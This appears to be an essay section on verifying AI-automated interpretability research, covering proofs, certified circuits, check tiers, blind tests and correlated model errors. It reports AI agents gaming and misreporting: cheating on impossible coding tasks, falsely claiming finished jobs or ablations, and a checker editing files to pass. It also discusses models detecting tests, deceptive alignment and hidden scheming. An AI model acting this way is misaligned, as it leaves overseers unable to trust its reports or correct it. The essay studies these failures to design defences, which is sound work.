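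This grading could suit agents' work, because the bound does not depend on who proposed the explanation. Gross's team asked in the slides for Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) whether people could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for explaining models if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, and offered the method as a possible measure of quality. But someone still has to turn each explanation into a general argument. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), people have done this by hand, and it is the main bottleneck for larger models. That paper tries to derive the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared between layers.

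### Circuits with guarantees

Verification software can also certify circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in image-recognition networks. Like ACDC, their program removes parts of the network one at a time. ACDC-style methods check each removal on sample inputs, whereas Hadad and colleagues required

|C(z) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

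where M is the network's output, C is the circuit's output with everything else fixed, δ is a tolerance, and the region contains every image within a small distance of a given set. Because there are infinitely many such images, the program cannot try them all. Instead it joins the network and the circuit into one larger network and passes it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole region.

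| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Circuit size is measured in neurons for the digits and in image filters for the rest. The certified circuits all held, by construction, and were only slightly larger. Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second.

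They also tested the choice of replacement values, which the GPT-2 study had not checked. A circuit may match the network when the other parts are set to their average activity but not when they are set to other values they could actually take. Depending on the images, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with averages matched the network across all such values.

A program that removes components one at a time can also keep parts it does not need. Hadad and colleagues give the example

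f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the answer, so the program keeps all of them. Removing the first two together changes nothing. The researchers proved that this cannot happen if a circuit has to hold for a wide enough range of replacement values.

Even then, the circuit may not be the only one. In another of their examples, a toy network combines six components with XOR, and its output always equals its second input. One component computes that output by itself, and two others compute it together. Both circuits are exactly right and contain nothing unnecessary. The toy networks that Méloux and colleagues studied also have more than one correct explanation.

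### How large the networks are

The size of the largest network with a guarantee depends on the kind of guarantee. The bounds on accuracy cover one-layer networks. Hadad and colleagues used standard test networks from the verification field and acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves something narrower about language models. Researchers often read features from a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, instead of the model itself. The stand-in can mislead them if it departs from the model on unusual inputs. In one example, the main features were about growing a pathogen before a word swap and about workplace culture after it, although the meaning was the same. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, the top 20 features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym had an overlap of 0.27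 in the worst layer, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove an upper bound on how far an autoencoder's output can be from the activity it is meant to reproduce, for every point in a region around a sentence. They also searched for the largest error they could find, so the true worst case lies between that error and the bound. Both figures rose in later layers, so the autoencoders are less accurate there. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the bound as part of its objective cut the bound by about 90%.

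Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features survive rewording. Part of the reason is that GPT-2's own next-word prediction changes for 21% of the single-word swaps.

Their main results are for GPT-2, but they report that the method also works on other model families, including the stand-ins for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each guarantee covers only one layer. A guarantee for a whole model would require every possible output of one layer to fall inside the region certified for the next, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 that region was about five times too small. The researchers also used AI tools to formalise their general proofs in Lean, whose kernel has checked them, but the figures for particular layers come from running the verifier.

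### What the theorems leave out

*formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise* describes a larger goal of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the compact-proofs work. Its researchers would like to use an understanding of a network to verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. The existing theorems fall well short of that.

An accuracy bound applies to the average over a stated set of inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists and doesn't limit how bad they are. This hardly matters for a network that picks the largest of four numbers. But if a model acts on people's behalf, the rare inputs may be the ones people worry about, and someone could search for them deliberately. Gross and colleagues note that their proofs bound each part of the input set separately, which would show where the errors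 might be. That still requires a definition of a right answer for every input, and nobody has one for most of what people ask language models to do.

Accuracy also depends only on a network's outputs, not on how it reaches them. A bound on accuracy therefore cannot show whether a network behaves well because it has the intended aim or because it expects a test. Barez and colleagues list the second possibility, deceptive alignment, as a failure that behaviour-based safety measures do not reliably handle.

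The theorems about circuits and stand-ins do concern the inside of a network, but people still have to work out what it means. Ladner and Althoff can certify that an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity to within δ, but the proof does not cover the label "pathogen" on one of its features, which comes from a language model's description. They add that an accurate autoencoder may have no feature for something unsafe, in which case nobody reading its features would notice.

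To prove that a model is not deceiving its users, somebody would have to define deception in terms of the model's parameters and activity, as Gonthier had to define a map. None of these papers attempts such a definition. If the definition were wrong, a proof could pass every check and still establish nothing about deception, just as Lean can accept a proof of a misstated theorem.

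## Which trust arrangements carry over to interpretability

Every case so far divides the work differently between people and machines. The table applies the four questions used for the GPT-2 study to ten of these cases and lists a known failure of each.

| Case | Who fixed the hypothesis space | Who proposed the answer | What checked it | What people took on trust | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
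| Adam | King's team, through its model of yeast and a gene database | Adam's software | Growth experiments, plus protein tests for a few genes | The model of yeast | Probably gave YIL033C the wrong function |
| Eve, repeating cancer studies | Authors of published papers, then the team's filters | The papers | Gene-expression measurements by two teams | One laboratory and closely related procedures | The software reversed one paper's finding |
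| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Kempe, Birkhoff, Heesch, Appel and Haken | Appel and Haken, with a computer's help | Purpose-written programs and human readers | The programs and a very long hand analysis | About 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors, in the hand analysis |
| Four-colour theorem, 2005 | The same people | Gonthier, from a 1990s proof | Coq's kernel | About 200 lines of definitions, Coq and the hardware | None known |
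| Kepler conjecture | Hales | Hales and Ferguson | Referees, then two proof assistants | A hand translation between the two assistants | Referees could not certify the original calculations |
| AI-written Lean proofs | Whoever wrote the formal statement | AI systems | Lean's kernel, often with other checkers | That the formal statement matches the claim | The kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
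| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | The network | Structures that outside laboratories measured | The confidence score, for unmeasured proteins | 10% of the most confident positions were over 2 Å out |
| A-Lab | The team and a database of ordered compounds | Software, which proposed recipes | X-ray patterns that its own software read | The software and the lists of known compounds | Counted known disordered materials as new |
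| Co-Scientist | Scientists, by setting a goal | Gemini agents | Laboratory tests of proposals that experts picked | That the agents had not already read the answer | A 2023 paper contained most of the phage-tail answer |
| Interpretability agent of Haklay and colleagues | Researchers, by supplying the circuit | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5, using published explanations | The published explanations | Claude remembered one of them |

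Most of these failures came from something that people trusted and the checker did not examine. Growth experiments could not correct Adam's model of yeast, and A-Lab's X-ray readings could not show that another laboratory had already made a compound.

### How strong each check is

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, sorts checks into eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and if it is hard for a system to pass without being right. The last two columns apply the survey's definitions to the cases and are not part of the survey.

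| Tier | Kind of check | Example from other fields | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifier | Coq's kernel | Proved accuracy bounds come closest |
| 2 | Tests that a program runs | The reducibility programs of 1976 | Ablation scores such as faithfulness |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Adam's protein tests | Ablation, in some respects |
| 4 | Sources that a reader can look up | Kosmos's links to papers | Comparison with published explanations |
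| 5 | Stand-in scores and learned checkers | A-Lab's fitting score | Predicting a neuron's activity from its description |
| 6 | Expert judgement | The Kepler referees | Researchers reading an agent's report |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Adam's log | Several agents giving the same explanation |
| 8 | A model's own judgement | Co-Scientist's tournament | A language model grading an explanation |

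Ablation fits two tiers because a program runs it automatically and, since researchers have the network itself, it is also an experiment on the real object. But in both tiers a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number, as Ding and colleagues note, so a correct number is not enough to establish a mechanistic claim.

The tiers grade individual checks, so one system can have claims in several tiers. A Lean proof is in the first tier, but the check that its formal statement captures the original conjecture may be only in the fifth or eighth. Ding and colleagues warn that people trust the less-checked claim more because the other is well checked. An interpretability agent could make the same mistake in a single sentence. In "Ablating this head halves the score, because the head copies names", a program has tested the claim about the score, but the claim about copying names may rest on the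 agent's opinion.

Some of the survey's rankings are debatable. It says nobody can talk a proof checker into accepting a wrong proof, which is slightly too strong given the Collatz bug. It also ranks confidence scores such as pLDDT inconsistently. The discussion groups them with the three weakest tiers, but the appendix lists them in the third.

A strong check may cover very little. Growth experiments supported Adam's claim about YIL033C, but people reading the literature, a sixth-tier check, later found that it was probably wrong. The ladder is useful for comparing checks on the same claim, but a field that used only the top tiers would leave many of its claims unchecked.

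### Hypothesis spaces that people fix

Interpretability researchers already use this arrangement, as in ACDC and the agent built by Haklay and colleagues. The arrangement makes answers easier to score because their form is known in advance.

The right answer may lie outside the list, as it probably did for YIL033C. A search limited to attention heads has the same weakness if MLP blocks also contribute to the behavior. So the arrangement needs a measure of what the list leaves out, such as Khadka's faithfulness score for a shortlist of connections. The software also needs a way to report that nothing on the list fits.

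People may also choose the wrong list. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They are most concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They include choosing research directions among these tasks. Their example of flawed judgement is the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought light waves needed. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

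Fixing the hypothesis space makes a search easier to check, but does not ensure that the hypotheses are the right ones to test. It works well for questions that earlier work has narrowed down, such as which known attention heads take part in a behaviour, but poorly for finding kinds of mechanism that nobody has described.

### A second, more direct test

The protein tests checked the results of Adam's indirect growth experiments more directly. The 2022 study of GPT-2 small similarly used two tests on attention heads such as 9.9. It measured what a head attends to, which shows the head's behaviour in particular sentences, and it ran a copying test that draws more directly on the head's weights.

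An agent's claims would need a pair of tests like this that could go wrong in different ways. Two tests on sentences from the same templates could share a flaw in the templates, and two ablations that use the same replacement values could share a mistake about what it means to switch a head off. Hadad and colleagues found that many circuits that worked with average values failed with other replacement values.

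Even the direct test has a limit, because testing one head alone would not have revealed the backup heads. Several explanations may also still fit the results after a second test, as in the toy networks that Méloux and colleagues studied.

Laboratory work offers less guidance for interpretability than it seems to. Ding and colleagues point out that an assay shows whether a result occurred but does not test an AI system's explanation for it. That often matters little in drug research, where a drug pair such as itraconazole and atenolol could be useful even if GPT-4 chose it for a mistaken reason. In interpretability, the explanation is usually what people want from the research.

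### What a second check is worth

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose agents produce 1,000 mechanistic claims, of which 100 are true. A check passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It therefore accepts 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so 36% of the accepted claims are false. In general,

false share = e(1 − p) / (e(1 − p) + sp)

where p is the share of claims that are true, s is the share of true claims that pass and e is the share of false claims that pass.

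A second check with the same pass rates would accept 5% of the 45 false claims if it were independent of the first, but might accept half of them if it shared many of the first check's weaknesses.

| Checks | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Two independent checks | 64 | about 2 | 3% |
| Second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 64 | about 23 | 26% |

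Both versions of the second check cost the same 16 true claims, but only the independent one removes most of the false ones.

The result also depends on how many of the proposed claims are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, the first check alone would accept 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, so 86% of the accepted claims would be false. Agents that produce more claims with less thought could lower the share of proposed claims that are true.

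Retrying does similar damage. If an agent may test each claim in ten different ways and report any success, and the attempts are independent, a false claim passes with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

and about 78% of the accepted claims are false. A-Lab's loop had the same weakness.

A second AI model may not be an independent check on the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen made little difference. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, and forecasting is a different task from interpretability. Even so, a check by another company's model may be closer to the last row of the table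 than to the second.

### A reviewed statement and a small checker

To check a mechanistic claim the way Gonthier checked the four-colour theorem, somebody has to turn it into a formal statement. For "head 9.9 copies a name", one attempt might be

Δ(x) ≥ t for every sentence x in S

where Δ(x) is how much the head's output adds to the logit of the name it attends to most, S is a set of sentences and t is a threshold. A reader would have to judge whether S covers enough kinds of sentence and whether t is large enough to count as copying. After that, the claim is no longer a matter of opinion. If S is small, a program can check every sentence. If S is very large, somebody needs a proof, and researchers have so far managed such proofs mostly for small networks.

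Researchers can protect a test from the agent being tested even without a formal proof. Lean's Comparator keeps whoever writes a solution from changing the statement or the checker. Interpretability researchers could similarly fix the test sentences and scoring program in advance and run them where the agent cannot edit them. This would be a second-tier check, but the agent could not improve its score by changing the test. The precaution matters because MechEvalAgent, itself a checker, sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

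The main limitation is that people can state only some of what they care about. Without a definition of deception, for instance, they might prove something easier, such as that one feature stays inactive on a set of inputs, and treat that proof as evidence of honesty.

### Blind tests run by outsiders

CASP works because laboratories supply answers that nobody has published. In interpretability, researchers can create such answers by planting behaviours in a network. AuditBench already does this, but the team that planted the behaviours also built the investigating agent. A closer equivalent of CASP would have outside organisers, use newly trained networks in every round and require entrants to explain their methods. The networks would have to be new, because Claude could describe the GPT-2 name circuit from memory.

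Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, so the organisers could instead test entrants on hidden experimental results. They would ablate parts of a new network, record how its answers change and ask entrants to predict those changes from their explanations. Nobody would need to know the correct explanation beforehand.

But a program might predict the results well without explaining anything, as AlphaFold 2 does for proteins. The organisers could include competitors that see only the network's inputs and outputs, and credit an explanation only for doing better than those competitors. That could be a demanding standard, because the three most successful tools in AuditBench did not look inside the network.

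### Logs and reruns

An interpretability agent can keep a log as easily as Adam did. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent made 6,382 requests to its tools, about 14 per component analysis. A log of these requests would show which experiments it ran, including any it left out of its report. It would also reveal false reports like those Tan described, in which agents claimed ablations that their code did not contain.

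Few research agents come with such records. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded in detail, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had released the seeds (the starting values of random processes) or the execution traces needed to repeat a run. For about two thirds, there was a disclosure of how many attempts were made and how the reported ones were chosen. This last figure is rough, because a second person who reclassified ten of the systems agreed with the first only 60% of the time on disclosure of attempts, compared with 90% on released material. Disclosing attempts matters because, as the ten-attempt example shows, a result is much weaker evidence if it was the best of ten.

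A complete log is useful only if somebody can find the mistake in it. The survey cites work in which frontier models searched the records of several cooperating agents for the step that went wrong, and found it about 14% of the time. People may do better, but they cannot read thousands of requests for every claim. They could instead read a sample of the log, or only the steps that a conclusion depends on.

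Other groups can rerun interpretability work cheaply if they have the same network, data and code, but outsiders usually lack access to the internal workings of a company's most advanced models. Published code is not always enough to reproduce a result. Ding and colleagues report an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. Of the studies whose code could run, none was fully reproduced.

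A successful rerun mainly rules out accidents and false reporting. Outsiders add more when they bring their own method or knowledge. Gašper Fijavž wrote new programs for the four-colour theorem. Leeman and colleagues had no new measurements of A-Lab's powders, but they knew which disordered compounds already existed.

### No agreed definition of a correct explanation

CASP's assessors can disagree about details, but they agree that a good prediction matches the measured positions of the atoms. Interpretability researchers have no such standard. Haklay and colleagues note that equally valid explanations may differ in level of abstraction or framing. Published explanations can also be too general. In the task about which box holds an object, the original researchers described a large group of heads as fetching the object's name, but the agent found several heads that did not consistently do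 so. When a component does a job on some sentences but not others, it is unclear whether the label is wrong or incomplete.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation of a network by whether it helps experts catch the network's mistakes, and whether a change based on the explanation fixes them. Some other researchers train systems to answer questions about a network's internal activity and judge them by how accurate the answers are. In Barez's example, an explanation shows a doctor that a model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor catches the error because she knows that the patient belongs to a group for which this does not hold.

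The two standards can conflict. Barez warns that a system trained for accurate answers might produce explanations that sound right but do not help an expert. But his standard depends on what the expert already knows, and a doctor can miss an error that a good explanation describes. A successful fix also shows only that the changed part affects the answer, and several explanations may be consistent with that. His proposal is a research plan, so no results yet show how often the two standards would conflict.

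Until researchers agree, they need to state the purpose of each claim. They should test an explanation meant to predict behaviour on new inputs, and test one meant to correct a model by attempting the correction. A claim about which algorithm the network uses needs tests that could distinguish that algorithm from its rivals, which is the hardest standard to meet.

### Agents that may share errors with the model they study

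Adam was unrelated to the yeast it studied, but an interpretability agent built on Claude may study another version of Claude, or a model from another company that learned from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Pairs of models did so more often if both were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and switching to a different type of network may not be enough to prevent it.

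These results come from question answering, so they are indirect evidence about interpretability, but shared errors could cause problems there too. If the agent and the model it studies share a false belief about medicine, the agent may accept the model's faulty reasoning and never investigate it. If both tend to make the same mistake when reading code, the agent may explain the model's mistake as correct behaviour.

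Similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained may also help. Barez cites research in which models trained to explain their own computations explained them better than other models trained to do so. So it would be reasonable to let a closely related model propose explanations and to verify them with something else, such as an ablation score or a scoring program that contains no language model.

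### A subject that may mislead its investigator

Yeast does not respond to the purpose of an experiment, but a language model might, because the text it is given can include clues that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a revealing name, and reviewers might not look for it. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle cues, so a test may reveal its origin in ways that a reviewer would not check.

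Researchers look inside the network partly because a model that gives reassuring answers may still have revealing internal activity. But they interpret that activity by seeing how it relates to behaviour, so if the model behaves differently during tests, they may mislabel a feature. AuditBench's networks resisted questioning because researchers had trained them not to confess. AuditBench did not address whether a network could learn, without anyone intending it, to make its internal activity misleading.

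The investigator can mislead people too. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the job in 29% of samples. Neither figure measures how often an interpretability agent would invent a result, but both suggest paying particular attention to cases where the honest report would be that no clear mechanism exists.

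Several of the arrangements need changes for this reason. Organisers of a blind test have to hide the answers from the entrants and the test's purpose from the network. They also have to keep old test networks and their solutions out of later models' training data, or those models may recognise them.

### Whether verifiable progress can be automated

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post for AI safety researchers, argues that AI could take over much of interpretability research because a program can verify progress.

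The definition of interpretability in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is broad. It covers any method that looks inside a network and does better than methods that use only its behaviour. The proposed set-up has four steps:

1. A research agent develops an interpretability method.
2. The method analyses a network once, before anyone reveals the tasks, and produces a description v. This could be a set of features or circuits.
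3. A second agent uses v to answer questions about the network that the first agent has never seen.
4. A program compares this with the second agent's work without v.

For each task, the research agent's reward depends on two differences:

gain in performance = performance with v − performance without v

saving in computing = computing without v − computing with v

A suitable question takes a lot of work to answer from behaviour alone but little to check. For instance, organisers could ask how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the network's score. Checking the answer takes a slow calculation, but they need to do it only once. The post estimates that about 25 such tasks would be enough. It predicts, with 66% confidence, that AI will automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030.

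This meets several of the conditions above. The tasks are hidden, the scoring program is fixed, and the comparison without v shows whether looking inside the network helped. It also doesn't need an agreed definition of a correct explanation, because it rewards usefulness.

That last advantage is also its weakness, because the research might produce something useful that nobody could interpret. A commenter raised this objection, and the author agreed that the result might not be interpretability in the current sense. The author gives a 40% chance to outcomes that at least largely break a network down into meaningful parts, such as circuits; 25% to a collection of special-purpose tools that offer people no systematic insight; and 15% to methods that use only behaviour and perform best on every task.

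The author also limits the claim to problems with well-specified objectives. A language model cannot serve as the judge, because the research agent would learn to exploit the judge's biases. For problems such as defining what it means for an AI system to seek power, nobody can specify a scoring rule in advance. A description that helps with short tasks may also not reveal a plan that extends over much longer ones.

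*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some evidence for the optimistic side. Its agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery, one fault at a time. Benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a method worked. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against people's single attempts. The team also had to detect and exclude the 2.4% of cases that involved cheating. The task was to change behaviour, so the results do not show whether agents can explain a network.

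Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such successes extend to the judgements that matter most for safety. They argue that even if agents are not scheming, training rewards research that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but a wrong conclusion that a model is safe could lead a company to release it before anybody finds the error.

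*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful. It distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, and expects people to do both. Researchers could, for example, measure how often an agent finds planted behaviours and use that record to decide how far to trust its other reports. AlphaFold's users do something similar when they rely on a confidence score that DeepMind tested on known structures. The essay also gives a reason for hope: other sciences, and research on making AI more capable, face similar difficulties, so many people will have reasons to solve them.

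Bowkis and colleagues would accept only part of this, because they think people can usually measure whether a model has become more capable but cannot directly measure whether it is safe. Interpretability involves both kinds of question. Researchers can easily measure whether ablating a head changes an answer, but they can't easily measure whether a set of such findings makes a model safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if every finding is correct, people can become far too confident when they combine findings that share assumptions, data or an underlying model. They doubt that existing proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI address this problem well.
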